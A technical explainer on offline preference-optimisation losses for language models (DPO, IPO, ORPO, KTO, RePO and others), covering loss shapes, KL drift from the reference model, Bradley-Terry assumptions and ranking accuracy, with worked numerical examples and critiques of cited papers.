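RePO replaces SimPO's logistic curve with a hinge. If M is the difference between the two average log-probabilities and c is a cut-off, its loss is max(0, c − M). Wu and colleagues show that SimPO approaches this shape as β grows. A pair that is 0.2 past the cut-off keeps a weight of 0.40 when β is 2 and 0.12 when β is 10. RePO gives it zero, so it stops contributing to training. In one of their runs, the share of pairs past the cut-off rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400. The cut-off still needs tuning, because quality fell when they set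 it too high.

#### ORPO: odds and a supervised loss

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also averages over tokens, but it compares odds. Let p(y) be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so that log p(y) is SimPO's average log-probability without β. The odds are p / (1 − p). Meng and colleagues give the loss as:

L_ORPO = −log p(y_w) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l))

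If p is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and their ratio is 1.5. The first term, which is the supervised one, is then 0.69, and the second is 0.51 before multiplication by λ. With λ at 0.1, the supervised term contributes over 90% of the loss.

This supervised part replaces the reference penalty. It directly raises the probability of the preferred response, so it would favour policy 1 over policy 2 in the previous section's table, although DPO gives both the same loss. But it pulls the policy towards the dataset's preferred responses, not towards the reference model, and these directions can differ if another model wrote the responses.

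#### KTO: one response at a time

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, for example with a thumbs up or down, rather than on pairs of responses. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss against a reference point, and that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size.

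KTO computes a value v for each response and, in the form given by *MR-Align* (2025), minimises the average of λ − v. With r as the implicit reward, this gives:

desirable response: λ_D × (1 − σ(r − z))

undesirable response: λ_U × (1 − σ(z − r))

The reference point z is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. A desirable response therefore has to gain more than the policy's average shift, and an undesirable one less. The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer compensate for having many more examples of one kind than the other.

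KTO keeps the reference model, both in r and in z. Although z contains the KL divergence, implementations treat it as a constant when they compute the gradient. It therefore moves the baseline but does not directly push the policy back toward the reference model, as a usual KL penalty would.

The shape also differs from DPO's. With λ at 1, the slope's magnitude is 0.25 when r equals z and 0.05 when r is 3 away from z in either direction. KTO therefore gives little weight to responses that are far on the wrong side, much like the Savage loss, whereas DPO gives a badly misranked pair nearly its maximum weight.

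### The stable preference loss

A more recent proposal changes f and adds a second term. Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, objects that DPO widens margins without limit although the optimal policy has finite ones. The alternative is:

L = −m e^−m − k e^−k, with k = α log(π_ref(y_l | x) / π(y_l | x))

The first term is lowest at the target, m = 1. Its slope is (m − 1)e^−m, which is −1 at the start (m = 0) and +0.10 at m = 3. Like the squared loss, it pulls back a pair that overshoots the target, but only weakly. The pull peaks at 0.14 when m = 2 and fades to 0.0004 by m = 10, where it has almost no effect.

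Tan claims that this makes training robust. Tan argues that DPO's gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor 1/π(y_l | x), which grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. In the new loss, the factor e^−m is supposed to shrink faster than 1/π(y_l | x) grows.

This is wrong for the usual values of β. The factor e^−m is proportional to the rejected response's probability raised to the power β. If β is 0.1 and that probability falls to a millionth of its value, e^−m shrinks only by a factor of 4, while 1/π(y_l | x) grows by a factor of a million. Their product goes to zero only if β is above 1. DPO's weight, σ(−m), shrinks at essentially the same rate as e^−m at wide margins, so the new loss has no advantage here. At m = 3, the new loss's slope is about twice the size of DPO's.

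The explosion is also less serious than it looks, because training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. Changing a parameter affects a probability in proportion to that probability, which cancels the factor 1/π(y_l | x). This leaves the gradient in the previous section, whose weight never exceeds 1. Xiao and colleagues use a similar argument against DPO, and the same reply applies.

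On badly ranked pairs, the new loss is much less robust than DPO. Its slope at m = −3 is −80, compared with −0.95 for DPO, so one mislabelled pair could outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. Its target is also no better justified than IPO's. Tan derives it by requiring the optimal margin to equal the reward gap, but the loss then sets a target of 1 for every pair, whatever its gap.

The second term is more promising. It is lowest at k = 1, where the rejected response has fallen to e^(−1/α) of its probability under the reference model. If both terms reach their minimum, the preferred response's log-ratio is 1/β − 1/α, so its probability stays at the reference value when α = β, rises when α > β, and falls when α < β. A loss that depends only on m cannot control the preferred response's probability in this way.

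With GPT-4 as the judge, the new loss beat DPO in 56.5% of comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B and 53.7% on Llama-3-8B. Tan does not report the β used for either loss, so the difference may come from tuning.

### What does the shape alone predict?

Tang and colleagues approximate f near m = 0 by its slope and curvature, which gives a rule for converting settings between losses. The slope term widens the margin and the curvature term penalises its square, so every smooth loss in the family initially resembles IPO with an effective β equal to the actual β multiplied by |f″(0) / f′(0)|. This ratio is 1 for the squared, truncated quadratic and exponential losses, and 0.5 for the logistic and Savage losses. For the same restraint, DPO therefore needs about twice IPO's β in Tang and colleagues' notation, or about four times τ in IPO's original notation.

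The approximation soon breaks down as m grows. For the logistic loss, it gives a slope of −0.25 at m = 1, close to the true −0.27. At m = 3 it gives +0.25, while the true slope is −0.05, so it wrongly predicts that minimising the loss would lower m. It does not work at all for the hinge loss, whose straight segments have no curvature.

The losses rank differently by their tails than by their curvature at zero. At the same β, losses whose gradient reaches zero or reverses should keep the policy closer to the reference model than losses whose gradient only shrinks. When Tang and colleagues trained models with all six losses at high β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses produced the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, the hinge loss came in the middle, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses produced the largest. The exponential loss has curvature at zero similar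 to the squared loss, but its results were closer to those of the logistic and Savage losses, whose gradients also shrink without reaching zero.

This ranking applies at a fixed β, which developers can change. A fading loss with a high β can keep the policy as close to the reference model as a squared loss with a lower β. Tang and colleagues found that models trained with different losses in the family reached similar peak quality after tuning. The shape of a loss is therefore a better guide to the settings it needs than to the quality of the resulting model.

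No choice of f determines where the probability goes. Every loss in the six-row table depends on the policy only through m, so none of them can distinguish between the two policies compared at the end of the previous section.

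## When does the built-in penalty fail to hold the model near its starting point?

In the original objective, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. In offline losses, this penalty appears only through the log-ratios in the margin, and β sets its strength. The penalty can fail in two ways. If every label for a pair favours the same response, β has no effect on DPO's optimum, a problem that IPO solves. The loss also uses only stored responses, so it does not directly limit how far the policy moves on other responses, and this remains a problem with IPO.

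### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider two responses, A and B, where every labeller prefers A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite score gap. The best policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of A's probability to B's by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. An infinite gap makes this factor infinite, so the best policy gives B zero probability whether β is 0.001 or 1,000.

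The penalty weakens gradually as labellers approach unanimity. Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and a share p of labellers prefers A. DPO's optimum is then:

π(A) = σ((1/β) × log(p / (1 − p)))

If 99% of labellers prefer A, raising β from 1 to 10 lowers A's probability from 0.99 to 0.61. If all labellers prefer A, its probability is 1 at both values of β.

People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of their labels is often unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A to B and three randomly chosen people label the pair, all three choose A with probability 0.8³, or 51%. When that happens, DPO has the same optimum as if nobody preferred B. With ten labellers the probability falls to 11%, but most datasets have only one label per pair, so they never show disagreement about a pair.

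By the same reasoning, the probability of a response that never wins goes to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be the more common case, because a small dataset contains many responses only once or twice. They argue that the policy should stay close to the reference model when there is so little evidence about a response.

They tested the argument on policies with only three possible responses. In the first test, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO pushed A's probability towards 1 at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference model as the penalty grew. Their second test, about a response that never wins, is less convincing because the dataset printed in the paper has A and B each beating the other once, and on such data DPO's optimum keeps the reference model's ratio of A's probability to B's.

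These policies also have a separate parameter for each response. A language model uses the same weights for all pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep its margins finite. Training also stops before the optimum, and it slows as the margins grow because the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks. If a margin could move freely under plain gradient descent, going from 0 to 10 would take about 145 times as long as going from 0 to 5. Adam can undo much of this slowdown when the gradients shrink together, because it rescales them. We can therefore use the certain-preference argument to predict the direction of training, but not how far a given run will go.

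### From ΨPO to IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the way the objective values a preference probability. Their general objective, ΨPO, makes this choice explicit:

maximise E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is sampled from the policy and y′ from μ, the distribution that produced the stored responses. The coefficient τ plays the role of β, and Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)) and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first term equals the average reward up to a constant, so ΨPO has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

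This choice of Ψ heavily rewards near-certainty. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to Ψ, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. At a probability of 1, Ψ is infinite, and no finite penalty can outweigh it.

IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. The same two changes then raise Ψ by 0.1 and 0.009, and Ψ never exceeds 1. The objective becomes the policy's win rate against μ minus the KL penalty.

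From here the derivation resembles DPO's. Let w(y) be the win rate of response y against responses from μ. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/τ). For any two responses the normalising constant cancels, which leaves:

h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′)) / τ

As before, h is the difference between the two log-ratios. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the optimal h always lies between −1/τ and 1/τ.

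IPO fits this equation by least squares. The dataset contains labels but no win rates, so the loss replaces the right-hand side with I/τ, where I is 1 if the labeller preferred y and 0 otherwise. The average label for a pair does not generally equal the difference between the two win rates, but the replacement still works because h is one term for y minus another for y′. When the loss is averaged over all pairs, only each response's average result against all its opponents affects the minimum, and that average is its win rate. Using each stored pair in both orders gives the target of 1/(2τ) from the previous section.

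In the two-response case, suppose again that everyone prefers A and that μ produces A and B equally often. A then faces B half the time and always wins, and faces itself half the time, which counts as a tie. A's win rate is therefore 0.75 and B's is 0.25. With a uniform reference model, the best policy gives A a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. This probability approaches 1 as τ approaches zero but never reaches it. The table gives A's optimal probability under both losses.

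| Labellers who prefer A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 99.99% | 0.9999 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

IPO's result hardly changes between 99% and 100% agreement, so it makes little difference if a few people who disagree are missing from the data. But for the same reason, IPO cannot represent the difference between a strong preference and a nearly universal one.

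### Restraint from an underfitted reward model

In the older pipeline, the reward model's scores stay finite even for a unanimous pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe this as underfitting, which developers encourage by regularising the reward model. If the gap between the two scores reaches only 5, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.993 at β = 1 and 0.62 at β = 10, so β again limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO loses this regularisation because it does not train a separate reward model.

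Early stopping can replace some of it. If a DPO run stops when the pair's margin is 5, the ratio of A to B is the same as in the pipeline with a gap of 5. However, a reward model's scores are also finite for responses outside the dataset, and Song and colleagues use this to limit the whole policy. If all scores lie between −R′ and R′, no policy's average score can exceed the reference model's by more than 2R′. The reference model pays no KL penalty, so a policy that beats it on the full objective cannot pay a penalty greater than 2R′:

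KL(π_RLHF ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

If scores lie between −5 and 5 and β is 1, the KL divergence is at most 10. Developers often clip or normalise scores, which enforces this kind of limit. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit, because the policy can raise the log-ratio of a response outside the stored pairs without directly affecting the loss.

### A penalty on stored responses only

Offline losses contain a different penalty in place of the KL divergence. In the approximation by Tang and colleagues from the previous section, it is the curvature term, which is proportional to the average of ½h² over the stored pairs. The KL divergence has a closely related gradient:

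∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[∇ ½h²], averaged over pairs of responses from π

This gradient treats the sampled pairs as fixed. Both penalties therefore push h towards zero, the offline penalty on responses in the dataset and the KL divergence on responses that the policy currently produces. The two sets may be similar at the start of training. As the policy moves away from the dataset responses, the offline penalty is still computed on responses that the policy rarely produces.

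The two policies compared at the end of the derivation section have the same h on the stored pair, and so the same offline penalty, although policy 2 has the higher KL divergence. The gap in KL divergence can be far larger. If policy 2 put its remaining probability of 0.883 entirely on one response that the reference model gives a probability of 10^−30, its KL divergence would rise from 0.106 to about 61, and the loss would not change.

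Song and colleagues prove that the policy can drift in this way even if its implicit rewards are almost correct on the responses that the reference model covers. Their proof does not require preferences to be certain. Their construction has three possible responses, and the reference model gives only the first two. Suppose the implicit rewards of those two are both too low by 0.1. If β is 0.1, the policy gives each of them e^−1 times the probability it should, and the remaining 63% goes to the third response. If β is 1, the third response gets 10%. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases because the reference model never gives the third response. A real language model gives almost every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could still be very large.

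They prove a similar result for IPO, whose target limits h on the stored pairs but does not fix the probability of either response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best policy only if the stored responses cover everything the reference model can produce. Their appendix gives a counterexample in which the reference model is uniform over three responses, A, B and C, but the data compare only A and B. If A always wins and τ is 1, every policy that makes A 1.65 times as likely as B minimises the loss. One such policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.20 and 0.47, and another gives them 0.033, 0.020 and 0.947.

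The built-in penalty can also allow considerable drift in ordinary training runs. Song and colleagues trained two small language models with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, and after one pass through the data the models' KL divergences from their starting points were 44.9 and 69.0. Adding an explicit KL penalty, measured on new responses from the policy, reduced these to 27.1 and 49.0.

### How closely does the offline penalty follow the KL divergence?

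Reducing one penalty does not always reduce the other, even though both are zero when the policy equals the reference model. Tang and colleagues showed this with an example that uses numbers in place of responses. The reference model is a mixture of three bell curves centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the policy is the same mixture shifted by c. The stored data come from three narrower bell curves at random positions.

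Both penalties are at their minimum at c = 0, but the offline penalty also has local minima at other shifts, some far from zero. A policy that starts near one of these distant minima can reduce the offline penalty step by step and still end up far from the reference model. Tang and colleagues needed at most five random attempts to find such a case.

Offline training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, where the two penalties agree, so the example does not show that a real run would get stuck like this. Tang and colleagues recorded the offline penalty and the KL divergence while training 700-million-parameter models to summarise text. The two rose and fell together when β was high, but when β was low, the offline penalty grew quickly and became a poor guide to the KL divergence.

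Tang and colleagues saw a difficulty even in the region where the KL divergence and the offline penalty moved together. The KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32, while the offline penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3.2. They describe the variation in the KL divergence as an order of magnitude more drastic and warn that small changes in the offline penalty can cause much larger ones in the KL divergence. This is right in absolute terms, but both quantities varied by a factor of about 100, so the offline penalty tracked the KL divergence quite well in relative terms. The breakdown at low β is more serious evidence, since the policy is also most likely to move far from its starting point there.

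The same breakdown limits the benefit of changing the loss shape. At high β, the squared loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than the logistic loss did, but at low β, all six losses led to similar KL divergences. Once the stored pairs no longer represent what the policy produces, reducing their margins does little to keep the policy as a whole near the reference model.

### Curvature and coverage

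Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse the loss shape and the data together. They compare the trained policy with a benchmark policy, π_b, which minimises the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, π_b is the best KL-penalised policy for the true reward. Their theorem limits the distance from this benchmark, not from the reference model:

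E[KL(π_b ‖ π)] ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R / 2) × Cε/c

- ε is the trained policy's expected loss minus the benchmark's.
- c is the curvature of the loss.
- R is the largest size that h can take.
- C measures how well the stored data cover the benchmark's responses.

Curvature appears in the denominators because a flat loss barely changes when h is wrong, so a policy can have nearly the lowest possible loss and still be far from the benchmark. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss flattens exponentially as the margin grows, so its guarantee weakens as the policy drifts.

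Agarwal and colleagues measured h and the curvature after training a 770-million-parameter model on a summarisation task. The average h was 73.2 with DPO and 4.7 with IPO, and the curvature at those points was 0.00066 and 2, respectively. Since e^73 is about 10^32, the theorem guarantees nothing useful about the DPO run. This alone doesn't prove that DPO fails, but the quality of its summaries did collapse in this experiment, while IPO's stayed stable.

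Some of the gap in h comes from the different values of β. The DPO run used β = 0.1 and the IPO run used β = 0.5. IPO's target for h is 2 at β = 0.5 and would have been 10 at β = 0.1. The theorem also measures each method against its own benchmark, so a tighter bound for IPO does not mean that its benchmark is the better policy. The squared loss recovers the true reward if the preference probability rises linearly with the reward gap, an assumption that Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

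The other quantity, C, relates errors on the stored responses to errors on the responses that the benchmark would give. If two policies agree on every stored pair but differ elsewhere, as policies 1 and 2 do, an error can be zero on the data and large outside it. In that case no finite C exists, and the theorem gives no guarantee, whatever the shape of the loss. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the original IPO analysis does not capture this role of the data. They recommend avoiding losses that flatten out and choosing more deliberately which responses to compare.

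Their coverage condition concerns only the benchmark's responses, whereas Song and colleagues require the data to cover the responses of every possible policy. The results are compatible because they concern different KL divergences. In the three-response construction with β = 1, the divergence from the optimal policy to the trained one is only 0.1, because the trained policy gives both good responses most of the probability that the optimal policy gives them. The divergence from the trained policy to the reference model is infinite, because 10% of the trained policy's responses are ones the reference model never gives.

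### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

The built-in penalty can also hold the policy too close to the reference model. DPO's loss can be low while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction" and examine how it affects the gradient.

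In their example, the preferred response's log-probability is 3 lower than the rejected one's under the reference model and 1 lower under the policy. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but the gap has narrowed by 2. With β at 1, the pair's gradient weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. A loss without the reference model would give the pair a weight of 0.73.

The choice of β exaggerates the effect. Yuan and colleagues used β values of 0.1 or 0.01 in their own DPO runs, and at 0.1 the same pair would keep a weight of 0.45. The policy would have to improve by 20 for the weight to fall to 0.12, though differences of that size are possible between long responses.

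Reference models often rank preference pairs wrongly. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the reference model used by Yuan and colleagues misranked about 45% of the training pairs, even though it had already gone through preference training. This count uses total log-probabilities, which tend to be lower for longer responses, so it probably includes pairs that were misranked only because the preferred response was longer.

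Their remedy changes the loss only for these pairs. If the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, the loss treats the reference as neutral between the two responses, so the policy gets no credit until it ranks the pair correctly. With otherwise identical settings, the model trained this way gave the preferred response a higher probability in 60.4% of evaluation pairs, compared with 55.9% for the DPO model. A judge model also preferred its answers to the DPO model's in 55.9% of comparisons.

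Yuan and colleagues report a much larger average relative improvement over DPO, 41.2%, but those runs also used a stronger reference model and an added target margin. On a chat benchmark with Llama 3 models, the full method scored 8.9 percentage points above DPO on average. Without the two additions, it led by 4.7 points, so the change to the loss accounts for about half of the improvement.

The remedy assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose a labeller made a mistake and the reference model ranks the pair correctly. Ordinary DPO reduces the pair's weight sooner, while the modified loss keeps pushing the model towards the worse response. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may therefore amplify label noise.

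## What do the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models assume, and what if they are wrong?

DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert preference labels into reward margins. If Bradley-Terry describes raters poorly, DPO may fit its data well and still learn preferences that no rater holds. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to avoid this assumption, so the benefit of IPO depends partly on how often the assumption fails and how much harm that does.

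### What a single score implies

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response to a prompt has one score, which is the same for every rater and does not depend on the response it is compared with. If p is the probability that a rater prefers one response to another, the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), equal the difference between their scores, so log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. For example, if two thirds of raters prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, the odds are 2 to 1 in each comparison, so the odds for A over C must be 4 to 1, meaning that 80% of raters prefer A to C.

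Preferences therefore have to be transitive, but transitivity is not enough for Bradley-Terry to hold. If only two thirds of raters preferred A to C, the order A, B, C would still be consistent, but Bradley-Terry would be wrong. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers a weaker requirement, that the response with the higher score wins the majority. Transitivity is necessary and sufficient for this requirement.

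The requirement applies to probabilities, not to individual labels. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0 and a labeller judges each pair independently, Bradley-Terry gives a 13% chance that the labels will be circular, so one such circle in a dataset is not evidence against the model.

The third assumption is that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on which other responses are on offer. Suppose A and B have equal scores, so half the raters choose each. If we add a near-copy of B with the same score, A's share falls to a third under the model. But raters who preferred A to B have little reason to switch to a second version of B. This matters in practice when one model writes all the candidates, because several of them may be near-copies.

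### From pairs to rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For K responses listed from best to worst:

P(y₁, y₂, …, y_K) = ∏ᵢ exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K))

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first response is ranked first with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67. The second response then beats the third with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.73. The ranking 1, 2, 3 therefore has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, and the reverse ranking has probability 0.02. The probabilities of the three rankings that place the first response above the second add up to 0.73, the same as under Bradley-Terry.

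DPO's substitution works here too. Each score rᵢ becomes the implicit reward gᵢ plus β log Z(x). The extra term multiplies the numerator and every part of the denominator by the same factor, so it cancels at each choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of what remains:

L_PL = −Σᵢ log(exp(gᵢ) / (exp(gᵢ) + … + exp(g_K)))

With two responses, the Plackett-Luce loss is exactly the DPO loss. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, point out that a longer ranking contains more information than any single pair from it. A ranking and the full set of its pairs contain the same information about order, since each determines the other, but the two losses count that information differently. A ranking of eight responses contains 28 pairs, and applying DPO to each treats them as 28 independent judgements. Plackett-Luce treats the ranking as seven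 successive choices, and it gives no probability to circular outcomes (A over B, B over C, C over A), which a ranking cannot produce.

A single observed ranking has the same weakness as a single label: the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow. Wu and colleagues start from a different worry, that the ranking may be wrong because of careless raters, near-ties or errors in a reward model. Their robust loss mixes the observed ranking with the worst possible one:

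L_robust = (1 − ρ) × L_PL(observed ranking) + ρ × L_PL(worst ranking)

The worst ranking orders the responses from lowest to highest current implicit reward, so it can be found with one sort rather than by searching every possible order. For the scores above, the observed ranking has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse ranking has a loss of 3.72. With ρ at 0.1, the robust loss is 1.02.

This also limits the margins. With two responses and ρ at 0.1, the robust loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or 2.2, the same margin that 90% agreement among labellers would give. In the offline experiments, the robust loss largely preserved performance on clean labels and helped most when the top of the ranking was badly corrupted. The convergence guarantees assume a log-linear policy, whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, so they don't cover a neural network that learns its features as it trains.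 The method also still assumes Plackett-Luce, so it protects against wrong labels but not against a wrong model of preferences.

### A circle that no scores can fit

Suppose three raters rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same proportions to show why scores can't represent these preferences. Each majority has log-odds of log 2, or 0.69, so the three add up to 2.08. In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores, which must add up to zero around a cycle.

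If all pairs are equally common and each has many labels, DPO's loss is lowest when the three implicit rewards are equal, which leaves the policy at the reference model. The average loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that could predict each pair separately.

An unbalanced dataset gives a worse result. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and gives A the highest score. It then predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, although two thirds prefer C. Omitting a different pair would produce a different winner. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. When no scores fit every pair, the choice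 of pairs therefore determines which errors the model makes.

Most datasets could not reveal this problem because they have only one label per pair. The three labels would form a consistent ranking two thirds of the time, and in those cases DPO would widen the margins without limit.

### Two groups and one score

Disagreement between raters distorts the scores even when the pooled preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of raters like detail and give a long answer 4, a medium one 2 and a short one 0. The other 40% give the opposite scores. Each group follows Bradley-Terry. Across all raters, long beats medium in 57.6% of comparisons, medium beats short in 57.6%, and long beats short in 59.6%. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two figures would require the third to be 64.9%, so no single set of scores fits all three.

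Every rater strongly prefers either longer or shorter answers, with gaps of 2. But the best fit puts the long answer only 0.23 above the medium one, and the medium one 0.23 above the short one, which describes a population that slightly prefers longer answers.

The weak preference can still produce an extreme policy. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the long answer 90% of the time and the short one, which 40% of raters like best, 1% of the time. RLHF has the same optimal policy.

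Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, describe this collapse onto the majority's choice as a general problem that also affects Nash learning from human feedback, a method that drops scores and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. They propose giving each user several responses to choose from. A suitably trained policy that offers k responses can guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1) against any policy that offers one, so four responses can guarantee 80%. This works only if the policy's responses stay varied. In the example above, four samples from the DPO policy would include a short answer only 3% of the time, compared with 80% for the reference model.

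Some datasets fit Bradley-Terry regardless of what people prefer. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model holds automatically if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the preferred source to its probability under the rejected one. The Olmo 3 recipe, which prefers a strong model's responses to a weak model's, comes close to this design. Even if the model fits well, the score is not a measure of quality, because it also rewards any stylistic habit that the strong model has and the weak one lacks. With β at 0.1, DPO's optimum raises this ratio to the tenth power, so a phrase that makes a response twice as likely to come from the strong model would make it about 1,000 times more likely under the policy.

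### A wrong preference model or a narrow policy?

DPO can also fail when Bradley-Terry is correct, as in Gopalan and colleagues' earlier example of a policy with only one parameter. That result also depends on the mix of pairs. If most comparisons had been between the best and second-best responses, training would have moved the policy in the right direction. Poor coverage is not the cause, because the reference model gives every response a probability of one third.

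The two problems need different remedies. A larger model can express more reward functions, but no increase in size makes a circle of preferences fit a set of scores. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate them mathematically. They measure the failure of Bradley-Terry by the "triangle-curl", which adds the log-odds around three responses, squares the sum and averages it over random triples. It is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. The lowest excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a model free to predict every pair separately, then satisfies:

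lowest excess loss ≤ (error from limited capacity) + (triangle-curl) / 24

For the cycle above, with each response in a pair drawn at random from the three, the triangle-curl is 0.96. The upper bound on the excess loss is 0.040, close to the true value of 0.038. A matching lower bound gives 0.018. A bigger network can remove the capacity term but not the triangle-curl term.

These results require both responses in a pair to come independently from the same distribution. They also require that no preference is certain, which excludes the case that motivated IPO. The lower bound further requires predictions and preferences to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from real data to future work, so nobody can yet use it to measure how badly a given preference dataset violates Bradley-Terry.

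In experiments on three datasets of human preferences, Dong and colleagues found that excess loss was often lowest when a model had an intermediate number of internal features. They split this loss into the part caused by information the features discard and the part caused by forcing the remaining preferences into scores. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they separate responses that the model previously treated as identical and so expose more cycles in the preferences.

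The split is correct, but it does not imply that richer features make the best achievable fit worse. A model can ignore extra features, so adding them to the old ones cannot raise the lowest possible total. An intermediate optimum is more likely due to limited data or imperfect training.

For a narrow policy, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a free parameter to the implicit reward of each stored response during training, so that the policy alone does not have to fit every preference. A penalty steers these parameters towards adjustments that would not change the best RLHF policy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This large gain does not confirm the explanation, because free parameters attached to individual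 responses can also compensate for mislabelled pairs.

### Do trained models rank their own pairs correctly?

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. It reports that most of the openly available tuned models it tested scored below 60% on common datasets, although DPO's derivation suggests that a trained model should usually rank the preferred response higher.

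The researchers compared this with the accuracy of a perfectly optimised model, which they calculated from β, the reference model's probabilities and the share of raters who preferred each response. The table shows results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several raters per pair. The figures for the perfectly optimised model are medians over a range of β.

| Model | Accuracy, total log-probability | Ideal | Accuracy, average per token | Ideal |
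|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gap between measured and ideal accuracy overstates how badly training failed. The ideal figures assume that the model trained on the same pairs used to test it, with the true share of raters who preferred each response, so the gap also includes any failure to generalise from other data. Response length matters too, since accuracy rises by 11 to 14 points when log-probabilities are averaged per token.

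The researchers avoided the first problem in their own training runs. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and checked 1,000 of the training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because margins widened on pairs that were already in the right order. To correct a pair, the loss on that pair has to fall below −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the preferred one. With β at 0.1 and c at 20, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to below 0.127.

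Higher ranking accuracy did not always mean better responses. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose together. Once the weights had moved far enough from their starting point, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling, so this was over-optimisation rather than ordinary overfitting.

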